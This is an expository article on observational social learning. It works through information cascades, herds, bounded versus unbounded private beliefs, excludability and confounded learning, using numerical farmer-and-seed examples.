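# Conditions for asymptotic learning in observational social learning models

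## The basic model: learning from other people's choices in turn

Observational social learning is the updating of beliefs from other people's choices. Examples include picking the busier of two unfamiliar restaurants and turning down a sound donor kidney because patients higher on the waiting list turned it down. The formal theory began with two independent papers, Banerjee's *A Simple Model of Herd Behavior* (1992) and Bikhchandani, Hirshleifer and Welch's *A Theory of Fads, Fashion, Custom, and Cultural Change as Informational Cascades* (1992). In both models, people decide one after another, each with a little evidence of their own and a view of the earlier decisions. A long line of fully rational people can settle permanently on a wrong answer, even though their combined evidence is more than enough to find the right one. Chen's *Herding with Multiple States* (2026) still treats this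 set-up as the canonical model, and its central question is whether people eventually take the correct action.

People may also behave alike because they fear punishment for deviating, gain from using the same technology as their neighbours, or like to fit in. Bikhchandani, Hirshleifer and Welch left those motives out to isolate the effect of information. In their model, people copy a predecessor only because the predecessor may have known something they don't.

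### The set-up

Suppose farmers are deciding whether to adopt a new seed. The seed's unknown quality, called the *state*, is equally likely to be good or bad. A farmer gets a payoff of 1 for adopting a good seed or rejecting a bad one, and 0 otherwise, so each farmer makes whichever choice is more likely to be correct. Each farmer chooses once, in a fixed order, after seeing every earlier choice.

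Each farmer also has one *private signal*, which is evidence that nobody else sees. In this example, it is the result of a small trial plot, which does well with probability p if the seed is good and 1 - p if it is bad, where p is greater than 1/2. Given the state, the plots' results are independent. The farmers know all this, and know that the others reason as they do. A farmer who finds the two choices equally good tosses a fair coin, and later farmers see the choice but not the coin toss.

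It helps to keep two probabilities apart. A farmer's *private belief* is the probability they would give to the seed's being good from their own plot alone: with p = 0.7, it is 0.7 after a good plot and 0.3 after a bad one. The *social belief* is the probability an outsider would give after watching the choices and seeing no plot at all. A farmer acts on both, and Bayes' rule combines them by simple addition once they are on a logarithmic scale. The *log-likelihood ratio* of some evidence is the logarithm of how much more probable that evidence is in one state than in the other. Since the two states start out equally likely,

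log [P(good | choices, signal) / P(bad | choices, signal)] = log [P(choices | good) / P(choices | bad)] + log [P(signal | good) / P(signal | bad)].

The left side is the farmer's final position, and the terms on the right are the social part and the private part, in that order. The farmer adopts if the sum is above zero and rejects if it is below. At p = 0.7, a single plot adds the natural logarithm of 0.7/0.3, about 0.85, if it did well and subtracts the same amount if it did badly. Uneven starting odds would only add a constant.

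### The first four farmers

The first farmer has only the plot to go on, so adopts if it does well and rejects if it does badly. Every later farmer can work out the first farmer's signal from that choice.

Suppose the first farmer adopted. The second starts from a social belief of 0.70, or +0.85 on the log-odds scale. A good plot raises the total to +1.69, and the second farmer adopts. A bad plot lowers it to zero, and the second farmer flips the coin to decide.

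A third farmer who has seen two adoptions adopts even if their own plot fails. The first adoption adds 0.85 to the log odds that the seed is good. The second adds less, because the second farmer may have adopted on a coin toss. That farmer adopts with probability 0.85 if the seed is good and 0.65 if it is bad, and the logarithm of that ratio is only 0.27. The two adoptions together add 1.12, and subtracting 0.85 for the failed plot leaves 0.27, which is a probability of 0.567 that the seed is good. The same thing happens at any p between 1/2 and 1, because the first adoption cancels the contrary signal and the second still adds some evidence in the seed's favour.

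The fourth farmer therefore learns nothing from the third, who would have adopted in either case. The fourth has the same social belief and a plot of the same quality, so he adopts too, as does everyone after him.

If the first two choices differ, the first two farmers' evidence cancels out. When the first farmer has adopted, the second rejects only if the second's own plot failed, so the third farmer knows that the first two plots gave opposite results. The third farmer is then in the same position as the first, and the fourth is in the same position as the second. The table gives the beliefs at p = 0.7.

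| Earlier choices | Social belief that the seed is good | Belief after a good plot | Belief after a bad plot | What the farmer does |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.50 | 0.70 | 0.30 | Follows the plot |
| Adopt | 0.70 | 0.845 | 0.50 | Adopts after a good plot, tosses a coin after a bad one |
| Adopt, adopt | 0.753 | 0.877 | 0.567 | Adopts |
| Adopt, reject | 0.50 | 0.70 | 0.30 | Follows the plot |

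After two adoptions, the third farmer is in an *information cascade*, a situation in which a person's best choice is the same whatever their private signal. A *herd* is a run in which everyone from some point on makes the same choice, as when every farmer from the third onward adopts. Both occur in this example, but *Information Cascades and Social Learning*, a survey by Bikhchandani, Hirshleifer and colleagues (2021), distinguishes a herd, which is a pattern in people's actual choices, from a cascade, which depends on what a person would have done with the opposite signal. An observer can therefore detect a herd just by watching the farmers, but has to know something about the plots to detect a cascade. *Pathological Outcomes of Observational Learning* (Smith and Sørensen, 1996) shows that with richer signals, herds must form even where cascades never do.

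### How often the line ends up right

Suppose the seed is in fact good. The first two farmers both adopt with probability p(1 + p)/2, which is 0.595 at p = 0.7. They both reject with probability (1 - p)(2 - p)/2, or 0.195. With the remaining probability, p(1 - p) = 0.21, they split and the next pair starts afresh. Every pair has the same chances, so the probability that the line eventually locks on to the correct choice is 0.595/(0.595 + 0.195), or in general

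p(p + 1) / (2(1 - p + p²)).

At p = 0.7 this is about 0.753. A farmer who ignored everyone else would be right 70% of the time, so seeing predecessors' choices, however many, adds at most about five percentage points. The second farmer does no better than the first. The third and fourth are right with probability 0.742, the fifth and sixth with probability 0.751, and later farmers improve very little on that. The gain is even smaller when signals are noisier. At p = 0.51, farmers late in the line are right 51.3% of the time, compared with 51% for a farmer acting alone.

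Cascades also tend to start quickly. Bikhchandani, Hirshleifer and Welch calculated that the chance that no cascade has started after an even number n of people is (p(1 - p)) to the power n/2. After ten people, this is about 0.0004 at p = 0.7, and it is below 0.001 even when the signals carry almost no information.

The figure of 0.753 depends on the assumption that an undecided person tosses a coin. In a revised version of the survey, Bikhchandani, Hirshleifer and colleagues (2021) have an undecided person follow their own signal instead. The first two choices then reveal two signals exactly, and the chance of a correct cascade rises to p²/(p² + (1 - p)²), or 0.845 at p = 0.7. Haddadan and Gao (2026), in *Social Learning of Ranking*, get the same expression from the gambler's ruin problem by treating the lead of one choice over the other as a random walk that stops at plus or minus two.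 *Information Cascades on Arbitrary Topologies* (2016), a study of the same game on networks, gives the chance of a wrong cascade as one in five in a version with urns, which matches the formula at p = 2/3. According to the earlier version of the survey, people realise less than half of the possible gain from pooling their evidence. That holds under the coin toss, but if undecided people follow their own signals, the share passes one half once p exceeds about 0.71. Under either rule, the chance of error stops falling after the first few people, however many more join the line.

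The outcome also hangs on who goes first. Two good plots followed by two bad ones lead everyone to adopt (at least if the tie-break does not intervene), and the same four plots in the reverse order lead everyone to reject. Banerjee has an extreme example with two restaurants. Diners start out thinking A the better with probability 51%, and of a hundred diners 99 have signals in favour of B. The one whose signal favours A happens to choose first. The second diner's signal cancels the first's, the slight initial advantage of A tips the balance, and the second goes to A regardless. All hundred end up there. Had the second diner acted on the signal for B, the third would have known of it and chosen B, and so would everyone else. Banerjee names this cost to later people the "herd externality". (Banerjee's formal model is a different one, with a continuum of options.)

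For the same reason, putting a slightly better-informed person first can make the group less accurate. If the first farmer's plot has an accuracy of 0.71 and everyone else's has 0.70, the second farmer and all later ones copy the first. They are then right 71% of the time, compared with 75% when all the plots are equally accurate.

A cascade rests on so little evidence that a small amount of new evidence can break it. At p = 0.7, the third farmer with a failed plot adopts on a margin of 0.27. A public report against the seed with an accuracy of only 0.57 would wipe out that margin, and farmers would go back to relying on their own plots, even if a million had already adopted. Bikhchandani, Hirshleifer and Welch calculated the effect of occasional public signals at p = 0.75, each as accurate as a private signal. By the thousandth person, the chance of being in the correct cascade is 0.81 with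 no public signals, 0.86 with an average of one, and 0.98 with an average of ten.

### If everyone could see the signals

The natural benchmark is a line in which each farmer can inspect all the earlier plots, and so doesn't have to infer their results from other farmers' choices. The social log-likelihood ratio is then the sum of the individual ones, and when the seed is good, each plot adds 0.34 to it on average at p = 0.7. By the law of large numbers, the sum grows in proportion to the number of farmers, as Hann-Caruthers, Martynov and Tamuz (2017) set out in *The speed of sequential asymptotic learning*, and the chance of a mistake falls exponentially.

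With symmetric signals, a farmer does best by following the majority of the plots. At p = 0.7, a majority of three is right 78% of the time, which is better than an endless line of farmers who see only choices and toss coins. A majority of eleven is right 92% of the time, and a majority of 21 about 97%. With 101 plots, the chance of error is below two in 100,000. So the farmers in the cascade model collectively have the evidence, but they stop passing it on because each chooses for their own benefit and has no reason to make a choice that would inform the next.

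Perhaps unexpectedly, public signals make people agree less in the short run. A cascade never reverses once it has begun. But when plot results are public, a run of bad ones can still change everyone's choice, because everyone sees each new result whether or not the plot's owner followed the others.

### Asymptotic learning

*Asymptotic learning* means that the probability that the nth person chooses correctly tends to one as n grows. The literature also uses two other definitions. One requires that, with probability one, the social belief tends to certainty of the true state. The other requires that, with probability one, everyone from some point on chooses correctly. All three definitions are equivalent in this model.

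Let q be the social belief after the nth farmer has chosen. An outsider who had to choose then could do no better than copy the nth farmer, who had seen all the earlier choices and also one plot. So, as Hann-Caruthers and colleagues point out, the probability that the nth farmer is wrong, given the choices so far, is the smaller of q and 1 - q. The overall probability of a mistake is the average of this over all possible histories.

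If the social belief tends to certainty of the truth, this average tends to zero, and the latest farmer is almost certain to be right. The converse requires that q converge. It does so with probability one because it is a bounded martingale, meaning that its current value is always the probability-weighted average of its possible next values. After one adoption at p = 0.7, for example, q is 0.70. It moves next to 0.753 with probability 0.79 or to 0.50 with probability 0.21, and the average of those is 0.70 again. If the chance of a mistake also tends to zero, the limit of q can only be 0 or 1, and it must match the truth because someone who uses Bayes' rule correctly has no chance of becoming certain of a falsehood.

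The definition by the run of choices follows from the same copying argument. Once q stays above one half, every farmer must be adopting, since a rejection would have left q at one half or lower. Conversely, if it is certain that every farmer is right from some point on, the chance that the nth farmer is wrong must tend to zero. All of this relies on each farmer having seen everything the outsider has.

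Asymptotic learning fails in the two-signal model under all three definitions. The social belief stays at 0.753 or 0.247, and the chance of a mistake stays at 0.247. Chen defines learning as expected utility reaching what people would get if they knew the state, and here it falls short by 0.247.

Whether people agree is thus a separate question from whether they are right. The farmers agree almost at once, but in about a quarter of cases they agree on the wrong choice. How quickly people become right, when they do, is another question. The survey by Bikhchandani and colleagues repeats the economist Gale's remark that very slow learning may look just like learning that has stopped.

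## Bounded and unbounded private beliefs

The farmers in the two-signal model get stuck in a cascade because no single plot's result can outweigh the two adoptions that start it. Real evidence varies more in strength, and one plot may give a faint hint while another may come close to proof. If a farmer late in a mistaken cascade could get a nearly conclusive result, that farmer would choose differently from those before, and everyone later in line would see it.

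Private beliefs are *bounded* if no signal can bring a belief within some fixed distance of certainty. They are *unbounded* if signals arbitrarily close to conclusive in favor of each state occur with positive probability. Smith and Sørensen proved in *Econometrica* in 2000 that, with two states and every earlier choice visible, asymptotic learning occurs if and only if private beliefs are unbounded.

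Whether private beliefs are unbounded depends on which signals are possible, however rare. One near-conclusive signal in a billion is enough. *Beyond Unbounded Beliefs* (Kartik, Lee and colleagues, 2021) points out that, with two states, the same condition for learning applies to any preferences under which the best choice depends on the state. Chen adds that it applies from any starting odds short of certainty. With more than two states, preferences and starting odds can both affect whether learning occurs. Bikhchandani, Hirshleifer and Welch found only failures of learning in 1992 because they assumed a finite list of signals, none of them conclusive. Any such list has a strongest signal, so beliefs are bounded.

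### Two kinds of trial plot

Suppose each plot produces a score s between 0 and 1. With the first kind of plot, the score has density 1/2 + s if the seed is good and 3/2 - s if it is bad. A high score is evidence that the seed is good, but even a perfect score is only three times as likely with a good seed as with a bad one. The farmer's private belief is 1/4 + s/2, which always lies between 0.25 and 0.75.

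With the second kind, the densities are 2s and 2 - 2s, so the private belief is s, which can be arbitrarily close to 0 or 1. Bikhchandani and colleagues use this pair to show that boundedness is a property of the beliefs, not of the range of the scores, which is the same in both cases.

### Why bounded beliefs block learning

If private beliefs are bounded, every private log-likelihood ratio lies between -M and M for some number M. For the first kind of plot, M is the logarithm of 3, about 1.10. Once the social ratio exceeds M, no signal can bring a farmer's total below zero, so a cascade begins and the social ratio stops changing.

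The social ratio cannot get far past M either, because each choice reveals only an average over the signals that would have led to it and so adds at most M. If the odds start even, the ratio therefore stays between -2M and 2M, and the chance of a mistake is always at least 1/(1 + e^(2M)). For the first kind of plot, this lower bound is 10%, and the actual chance is higher.

To find it, let the odds that the seed is good be x to 1. Bayes' rule gives the odds after an adoption as

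x(7 + 3x) / (1 + 5x).

Starting from even odds, successive adoptions raise x to 1.67, 2.14, 2.46 and 2.66. The odds approach 3, the point at which no signal could change a farmer's choice, but never reach it, and later farmers learn less from each adoption than from the one before. This is a *limit cascade*, in which choices settle and the social belief stops short of certainty, though each person's signal could still have changed their choice. In the two-signal model, the social belief jumps past the point where signals can affect choices, and a true cascade begins.

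The social belief must end up near 0.75 or near 0.25, because at any belief in between, both choices are still possible and informative. Since the social belief is a martingale that starts at 0.5, the two limits are equally likely. A lasting run of adoptions is therefore right 75% of the time, compared with 62.5% for a farmer deciding alone, but adding more farmers does not raise accuracy above that. If the seed is bad, there is about a 15% chance that every farmer adopts it, starting with the first.

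*A Practical Approach to Social Learning* (Ban and Koren, 2020) shows that whether bounded beliefs lead to a true cascade or a limit cascade depends on how the signals are distributed. In one calculation, each person's signal has its own accuracy, drawn uniformly from between some floor and 0.8. True cascades can start only if the floor is about 0.62 or higher. The type of cascade hardly affects the group's accuracy, since the belief stops short of certainty either way. A modest public report can also break a limit cascade about as easily as a true one.

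### Why unbounded beliefs produce learning

The other half of the proof starts from the fact that the social belief converges, which follows from its being a bounded martingale. A betting argument shows why. The social belief is the fair price of a ticket that pays 1 if the seed is good, so no trading rule can have a positive expected profit. A trader who buys whenever the price drops below 0.4 and sells whenever it climbs above 0.6 earns at least 0.2 per completed round and loses at most 0.4 on a last, unsold ticket. The expected number of completed rounds is therefore at most two, so the price cannot swing between 0.4 and 0.6 forever. The same argument applies to any other pair of levels, so the price must converge.

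Suppose the belief settles strictly between 0 and 1, say at 0.9. With unbounded private beliefs, some signals would still lead a farmer to reject and others to adopt, and adoption would be more likely if the seed is good. Every further choice would then shift the belief by an amount that does not shrink to nothing, so the belief could not have settled. Bikhchandani and colleagues argue similarly that an outsider watching the line would receive an endless stream of two-valued signals of roughly constant quality, and would therefore become certain.

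For the second kind of plot, Smith and Sørensen calculated that each adoption adds exactly 2 to the odds that the seed is good, and each rejection adds exactly 2 to the odds that it is bad. If the odds are 9 to 1 in favour, the next choice moves them either to 11 to 1 in favour or to 19 to 9 against. The odds therefore cannot settle at any finite value.

So the social belief tends to 0 or 1. Since correctly applying Bayes' rule never makes anyone certain of something false, asymptotic learning follows.

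The intuition, according to Kartik and colleagues, is that a group cannot stay on a wrong choice if somebody will eventually get a signal that rules it out. But the theorem concerns only the limit. Kavaler (2019) stresses in *On uniform boundedness of sequential social learning* that a person at any finite point in the line may still choose wrongly.

### One contrary choice against a long run

After a thousand farmers have adopted a bad seed, the social belief is very high, yet a single rejection outweighs all thousand adoptions. This result, which the proof does not explain, is called the *overturning principle*.

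Later farmers can infer that the farmer who rejected the seed had seen the same thousand adoptions and, after looking at the plot, still thought the seed was more likely bad than good. They don't know exactly what the plot showed, but every result that could have led to a rejection would have left that farmer's belief that the seed was good at one half or lower. An outsider's belief after the rejection is an average of those possible beliefs, so it is also at most one half. After a longer run of adoptions, only stronger evidence from the plot could have led to a rejection, so this limit holds however long the run was.

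The table shows both kinds of plot over an unbroken run of adoptions. An outsider would calculate the listed chance of a rejection by averaging over the two states, weighted by the social belief.

| Adoptions so far | Bounded: social belief | Bounded: chance the next farmer rejects | Bounded: belief after a rejection | Unbounded: social belief | Unbounded: chance the next farmer rejects | Unbounded: belief after a rejection |
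|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.625 | 0.227 | 0.431 | 0.750 | 0.156 | 0.300 |
| 2 | 0.682 | 0.115 | 0.460 | 0.833 | 0.074 | 0.313 |
| 4 | 0.727 | 0.037 | 0.485 | 0.900 | 0.028 | 0.321 |
| 8 | 0.747 | 0.005 | 0.498 | 0.944 | 0.009 | 0.327 |

With the second kind of plot, a rejection after a million adoptions would still bring the social belief down to just under one third. The principle also holds for bounded beliefs, as long as the line has not entered a true cascade. But when beliefs are bounded, rejections cannot be relied on to occur.

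*Information Aggregation and Social Networks* (Noguchi, Sato et al., 2026) describes how a series of reversals can reveal stronger and stronger signals, since each person who reverses the pattern of choices must have had enough evidence to outweigh that of the last person who did. This fits the signals the paper considers, which come in weak and strong grades, but it isn't a general rule. With the second kind of plot, rejecting after eight adoptions requires a private belief below 0.056, but the next farmer needs only a private belief above 0.673 to switch back.

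The principle also requires everyone to know that the others reason correctly. Smith and Sørensen consider lines in which a known fraction of people always make the same choice, whatever the evidence. Suppose that one farmer in a hundred rejects every new seed. At a social belief of 0.944, a rejection lowers the belief only to about 0.65, because it may well have come from one of these farmers, so the next farmer will probably adopt. The other farmers still learn the truth eventually if private beliefs are unbounded, so learning does not require that a single dissenter be able to change what everyone afterwards chooses.

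### Why herds still form

With unbounded beliefs, every farmer has some chance of choosing differently from the farmers before, but with probability one a herd eventually forms and choices stop changing.

The overturning principle gives a short proof that herds form. After any adoption the social belief is at least one half, and after any rejection it is at most one half. The social belief must converge, so if adoptions and rejections both continued forever, it would have to converge to exactly one half. But at one half a farmer follows the plot, so the choice is informative and moves the belief away again. One of the two choices must therefore stop occurring. The proof does not depend on the strength of the signals, so herds form whether private beliefs are bounded or unbounded.

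With the second kind of plot, a herd can last even though each member could have left it. If the seed is good and the first n farmers have all adopted, the next one rejects with probability 1/(2n + 2)². These probabilities shrink quickly enough to have a finite sum, and the probability that nobody ever rejects is 2/π, about 0.64. If the seed is bad, the next farmer rejects with probability roughly 1/(n + 1). This also shrinks to zero, but so slowly that the sum is infinite, and some farmer is certain to reject eventually.

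With the first kind of plot and a bad seed, the chance of a rejection eventually falls by about three eighths with every adoption. The sum of these chances is finite, so a wrong herd can last. The theorem's conclusion therefore depends on whether the chance of dissent from a wrong herd falls slowly enough. Even when it does, the group may make many wrong choices first. Brandl, Huang and Jain (2026) note in *On the Inefficiency of Social Learning* that with unbounded beliefs the number of wrong choices is finite with probability one, but its average can be infinite, as it is for the second kind of plot.

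### Strong evidence in one direction only

Signals can be stronger in one direction than the other. In one of Smith and Sørensen's examples, the score s is spread evenly between 0 and 1 if the seed is good and has density 3/2 - s if it is bad. Private beliefs that the seed is good then range from 0.4 to 0.667. The line settles on the right choice with probability 0.75 if the seed is good and 0.5 if it is bad.

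In the extreme case, a signal is unbounded on one side and bounded on the other. A very large harvest might nearly prove that a seed is good, while bad weather could always explain a poor one. For example, the private belief that the seed is good might come arbitrarily close to 1 but never fall below 0.25.

Suppose first that the seed is good but farmers are rejecting it. As long as the social belief is above zero, some harvests would still lead a farmer to adopt, so rejections remain informative and the belief cannot settle at a low value above zero. It cannot converge to zero either, because that would mean becoming certain that a good seed is bad. Farmers therefore cannot keep rejecting a good seed forever.

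Suppose that the seed is bad and the farmers are adopting it. The strongest possible evidence against the seed multiplies the odds that it is good by one third, so once the social belief reaches 0.75, no harvest can make a farmer reject it, and all later farmers adopt it too. Because the social belief is a martingale that starts at 0.5 and ends either at zero or at some value v of at least 0.75, it ends at v with probability 1/(2v). If the seed is bad, farmers therefore adopt it permanently with probability (1 - v)/v. This is at most one third, and exactly one third if v is 0.75, as in a limit cascade.

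A lasting consensus against the seed is certain to be right, but one in its favour may be right only three times in four, even though every farmer in it has reasoned perfectly. Chen's condition of *escapability* captures this difference by requiring that signals can supply arbitrarily strong evidence against each choice. Here, the choice to adopt fails that test. With two states, escapability for both choices is equivalent to unbounded beliefs.

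### Can anyone tell which case applies?

Bikhchandani and colleagues object to this distinction. They argue that no data can separate a world in which extremely strong signals are extremely rare from one in which they do not exist, so a modeller may assume whichever is more convenient. If ten thousand people were checked and none had a near-conclusive signal, the 95% upper confidence limit on the frequency of such signals would be about three in ten thousand, while the theorem requires only that the frequency be above zero.

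A routine statistical assumption can determine whether private beliefs are bounded without anyone noticing. Suppose the plot's score, s, is normally distributed with a standard deviation of 1 and a mean of 1 if the seed is good or 0 if it is bad. The private log-likelihood ratio is then s - 1/2, which has no upper or lower limit, so asymptotic learning follows. But when the seed is bad, only about three farmers in a million get evidence against it stronger than 148 to 1. Learning therefore depends on the far tail of the distribution, whose shape is hard to check. Bikhchandani and colleagues observe, however, that much real evidence comes in a few coarse grades, such as a friend's "yeah" when asked whether a film is worth seeing. If none of the grades is conclusive, beliefs are bounded.

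Whether beliefs are bounded makes little difference in short sequences. Most of the theory concerns the limit, so Ban and Koren studied short sequences and calculated the probability of a contrary choice after eight identical ones. It was 0.0021 when no signal is more than 55% accurate and 0.0556 when beliefs are unbounded. They take the gap as a sign that boundedness matters once a run is long enough. But they weight the two states equally, even though eight identical choices make one state much more likely. Weighting the states by the social belief reduces the unbounded figure to 0.009, as in the table above. With that weighting, a contrary choice is more likely under bounded beliefs than under unbounded ones until the sixth adoption.

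The theorem guarantees little for a finite group, as a mixture of the two kinds of plot shows. Suppose that one plot in a million is of the second kind and the rest are of the first. Private beliefs are then unbounded, so an endless line of farmers is certain to learn. In a line of a thousand farmers, though, the chance that anyone has the rarer kind of plot is one in a thousand. About a quarter of such lines will end on the wrong choice, just as if the rare plots did not exist. Once a wrong herd has formed and every farmer with an ordinary plot follows it, the first dissenter will on average be more than two million farmers away.

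The objection has less force against a graded version of the theorem. In *Social Learning Equilibria*, Mossel, Mueller-Frank and colleagues (2012) show that when private beliefs range from b to 1 - b, any herd among rational people with independent signals is right with probability at least 1 - b. When farmers choose in sequence, some signals can still change a farmer's choice while the social belief in the herd's choice is below 1 - b, so the belief cannot settle there. The result does not require people to act one at a time, and it has no sharp break between bounded and unbounded beliefs. If b is one in a million, the herd is wrong with probability at most one in a million, and it would be pedantic to call that a failure to learn.

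However, a herd has reliability 1 - b only once it has finished forming, and the strongest signals may take a long time to turn up. For a group of a given size, how often strong signals occur matters at least as much as whether their strength is bounded. Suppose that one farmer in fifty gets a plot that is 99% accurate, and the rest have plots of the first kind. Beliefs are bounded, so learning fails under the theorem. Yet after a thousand farmers, the line will be right about 99% of the time, compared with about 75% for the unbounded line, where one plot in a million is exceptional.

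## Many possible answers and different preferences

Farmers often have to distinguish between more than two possibilities. Suppose farmers in a newly settled district don't know whether its long-run rainfall is low (1), moderate (2) or high (3), and each level is equally likely. Each farmer has one private rain gauge reading, normally distributed around the true level with a standard deviation of 1. If only two levels were possible, these readings would make private beliefs unbounded, and learning would follow.

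With three levels, a very high reading nearly proves that rainfall is not low, and a very low one nearly proves that it is not high, but no reading comes close to proving that it is moderate. A reading of s is e^(1.5 - s) times as likely under low rainfall as under moderate rainfall, and e^(s - 2.5) times as likely under high rainfall as under moderate. The product of these two ratios is always 1/e, about 0.37, so they cannot both be close to zero. A reading of 5 cuts the probability of low rainfall to 0.2%, but it makes high rainfall twelve times as likely as moderate. The strongest evidence for moderate rainfall is a reading of exactly 2, which raises its probability from 33% to only 45%.

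With several states, beliefs are "unbounded" if, for each state, some signal can make a person nearly certain of it. Kartik and colleagues show that this is impossible when higher signals always favour higher states, as they do in most textbook examples. They credit Arieli and Mueller-Frank (2021) with proving that unbounded beliefs are still necessary and sufficient for learning to occur under all possible preferences. For the preferences that people are likely to have, much weaker evidence can be enough.

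### Giving up a wrong choice without knowing the right one

Whether the gap in the middle matters depends on what the farmers are choosing between. Suppose they can plant a hardy crop, which always yields half a unit less than the best possible harvest, or a delicate one, which yields the best possible harvest if rainfall is moderate and one unit less otherwise. The delicate crop is worth planting only if moderate rainfall is more than 50% likely. No reading raises that probability above 45%, so the first farmer plants the hardy crop whatever the reading. The second farmer learns nothing from that choice and also plants the hardy crop, as does everyone after. In a third of such districts, rainfall is moderate and they would all have done better with the delicate crop.

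Now suppose that farmers choose between a crop suited to low rainfall and one suited to moderate rainfall, and that the loss from each crop is the square of the difference between actual rainfall and the crop's ideal level. The low-rainfall crop is better if rainfall is low, and the other is better if rainfall is moderate or high, so farmers don't need to single out moderate rainfall to choose between them. However confident they have become, short of certainty, a low enough reading would still lead one of them to plant the low-rainfall crop, and a high enough reading would lead one to plant the other. Their choices therefore keep conveying information, and they learn which crop to plant.

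Kartik and colleagues call the property that separates these cases *excludability*. It concerns, for any two choices A and B, the set of states in which A is strictly better and the set in which B is strictly better. From any starting belief that doesn't rule out the first set, some signals must be able to make a person arbitrarily sure that the state is in the first set rather than the second. A single signal must therefore count against all the states favouring B at once. The same must hold with A and B swapped. In the rainfall example, one reading can separate moderate from low and another can separate moderate from high, but no reading does both.

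To show that excludability is enough, Kartik and colleagues reduce the problem to a single person's decision. They call a belief *stationary* if the same choice is best after every possible signal. If everyone sees all earlier choices, the social belief converges, as it does with two states, and its limit must be stationary. So farmers can get permanently stuck only at a stationary belief under which a different choice would be better in some state that is still possible. Excludability rules such beliefs out. If everyone is planting crop A and crop B would be better in some state that is still possible, then after some reading a farmer would conclude that B is better and stop planting A, which means the belief was not stationary. The result also holds when people see only some of their predecessors, as long as the network has expanding observations, but the proof is different.

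The farmer who gives up A may not switch to the right crop. Kartik and colleagues simulate a case with three choices, which can be read as one crop for each rainfall level. The crops for low and high rainfall earn 1 in their own conditions, nothing in moderate rainfall and -0.3 at the opposite extreme. The moderate crop earns 0.2 in moderate rainfall and nothing otherwise. Rainfall is moderate, but farmers initially give this a probability of only 10%, against 35% for low and 55% for high. If the readings have a standard deviation of 1.2, no reading could lead the first farmer to plant the right crop.

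The early farmers plant one wrong crop or the other, but they never settle on either, because a high enough reading will move someone off the dry-country crop and a low enough one will move someone off the wet-country crop. This switching is evidence of moderate rainfall. Eventually the social belief in moderate rainfall is high enough that some readings make the moderate crop worth planting, and the farmers end up settling on it. If low and high rainfall are equally likely by then, this happens at a social belief of about 55%. With only two states, any reading that moves someone off the wrong answer also moves them to the right one, because there is no third option.

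### Where excludability holds

The first broad case in which Kartik and colleagues establish excludability requires ordered states, such as rainfall levels. Preferences have *single-crossing differences* if, for any two choices, the preference between them reverses at most once as the state rises. The dry-country and moderate crops meet this condition, but the hardy and delicate crops don't, because the hardy one is better at low rainfall, worse at moderate and better again at high.

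The matching condition on evidence is *directionally unbounded beliefs*. For every state, some signals must make a person nearly certain that the true state is at least that high, and others that it is at most that high, but no signal has to do both. Normally distributed readings meet this condition because very high readings do the first and very low readings do the second. Single crossing puts all the states that favour A on one side of those that favour B, and directionally unbounded beliefs let a signal separate the two sides, so together they give excludability. If beliefs are not directionally unbounded, learning fails for some single-crossing preferences, and if preferences violate single crossing, learning from normally distributed readings fails for some set of choices.

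The words "some set of choices" matter because extra options can let farmers learn when they would otherwise be stuck. Suppose that, besides the hardy and delicate crops, farmers can plant one crop that loses nothing at low rainfall and another that loses nothing at high rainfall, with each losing a full unit elsewhere. Farmers with extreme readings will plant these crops, and later farmers can infer from how often they do so whether rainfall is moderate. The line can then learn to plant the delicate crop, even though excludability still fails for the original pair. Extra options do not always help, however. Kartik and colleagues give an example with infinitely many states, each with its own best choice, in which a safe option that loses very little has the highest expected payoff after every signal for some starting beliefs.

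The second broad case covers states with several dimensions, such as rainfall and temperature. Preferences are *intermediate* if, for any two choices that are each better than the other in some states, a straight line (or a flat plane, in higher dimensions) separates the states where one is better from those where the other is. Wanting the choice closest to the true state is an example. Evidence has a *location-shift* form if a reading equals the true state plus noise whose distribution is the same in every state. Kartik and colleagues prove that, with such preferences and evidence, learning occurs if the tails of the noise eventually fall off faster than an exponential curve.

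Suppose the noise is normal with a standard deviation of 1 in every direction, and the true state lies a distance d from the dividing line. A reading that overshoots the true state by t, directly away from the line, is at least t + d from every state on the wrong side. The reading is therefore at most e^(-td - d²/2) times as likely under any of those states as under the true state. If d is 1, this bound is about 3% for an overshoot of 3 and 0.003% for an overshoot of 10. The same bound applies to every wrong-side state and goes to zero as t grows, as excludability requires.

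With exponential tails, learning fails even when there are only two states. If the density of the noise is proportional to e^(-distance), no reading, however extreme, can favour one state over another a unit away by more than e to 1, or about 2.7 to 1. The result therefore still depends on the far tail of the evidence, and the objection that nobody can check that tail applies here too. The objection is somewhat weaker here because Kartik and colleagues also show that when excludability nearly holds, in a sense they make precise, people's eventual payoffs are close to what they would get if they knew the state.

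### Opposed preferences and confounded learning

Farmers may also want different things. Suppose a new seed suits either hills or valleys, and nobody knows which. Hill farmers make up 70% of the population and valley farmers 30%, and someone who sees a choice can't tell which type of farmer made it. A hill farmer gains 1 by adopting a seed that suits hills, or by keeping the old seed if the new one suits valleys. A valley farmer gains 2 by adopting a seed that suits valleys, or 1 by keeping the old seed if the new one suits hills. Hill farmers therefore adopt if the new seed is more likely to suit hills than valleys, while valley farmers adopt unless it is more than twice as likely to suit hills as valleys.

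Each farmer's plot has a score s between 0 and 1. Scores are uniformly distributed if the seed suits valleys and have density 3/2 - s if the seed suits hills, so a score of s multiplies the odds that the seed suits hills by 3/2 - s. If earlier choices have brought those odds to 5 to 3, hill farmers adopt the seed when their score is below 0.9, and valley farmers adopt it when theirs is above 0.3.

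| | If the seed suits hills | If the seed suits valleys |
|---|---|---|
| Hill farmers who adopt | 94.5% | 90% |
| Valley farmers who adopt | 59.5% | 70% |
| All farmers who adopt | 84% | 84% |

If the seed suits hills, hill farmers adopt more often and valley farmers less often, and the two differences cancel exactly in the total. The next choice therefore carries no information, and neither does any later one. Smith and Sørensen named this *confounded learning*. Learning stops because people with different preferences together produce the same mix of choices in every state. It differs from a cascade in that everyone still acts on private evidence, and from a herd in that both choices continue forever. If the seed suits valleys, only 28% of farmers choose correctly, and that share never improves. An observer who could tell hill farmers from valley farmers would still learn from each choice.

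Beliefs that come near odds of 5 to 3 tend to be drawn toward them. Close to that point, each adoption shrinks the remaining gap by about 29%, and each rejection multiplies it by 2.5. Weighted by how often the two choices occur, the average factor is exactly one, as it must be for a martingale. But successive factors multiply, so the long-run change depends on their geometric mean, which is 0.87. The gap therefore typically shrinks by about 13% per farmer. This result doesn't depend on the particular numbers chosen here, because the geometric mean of unequal positive numbers is always below their ordinary average. Smith and Sørensen prove that confounded points attract nearby beliefs except for coincidental parameter values.

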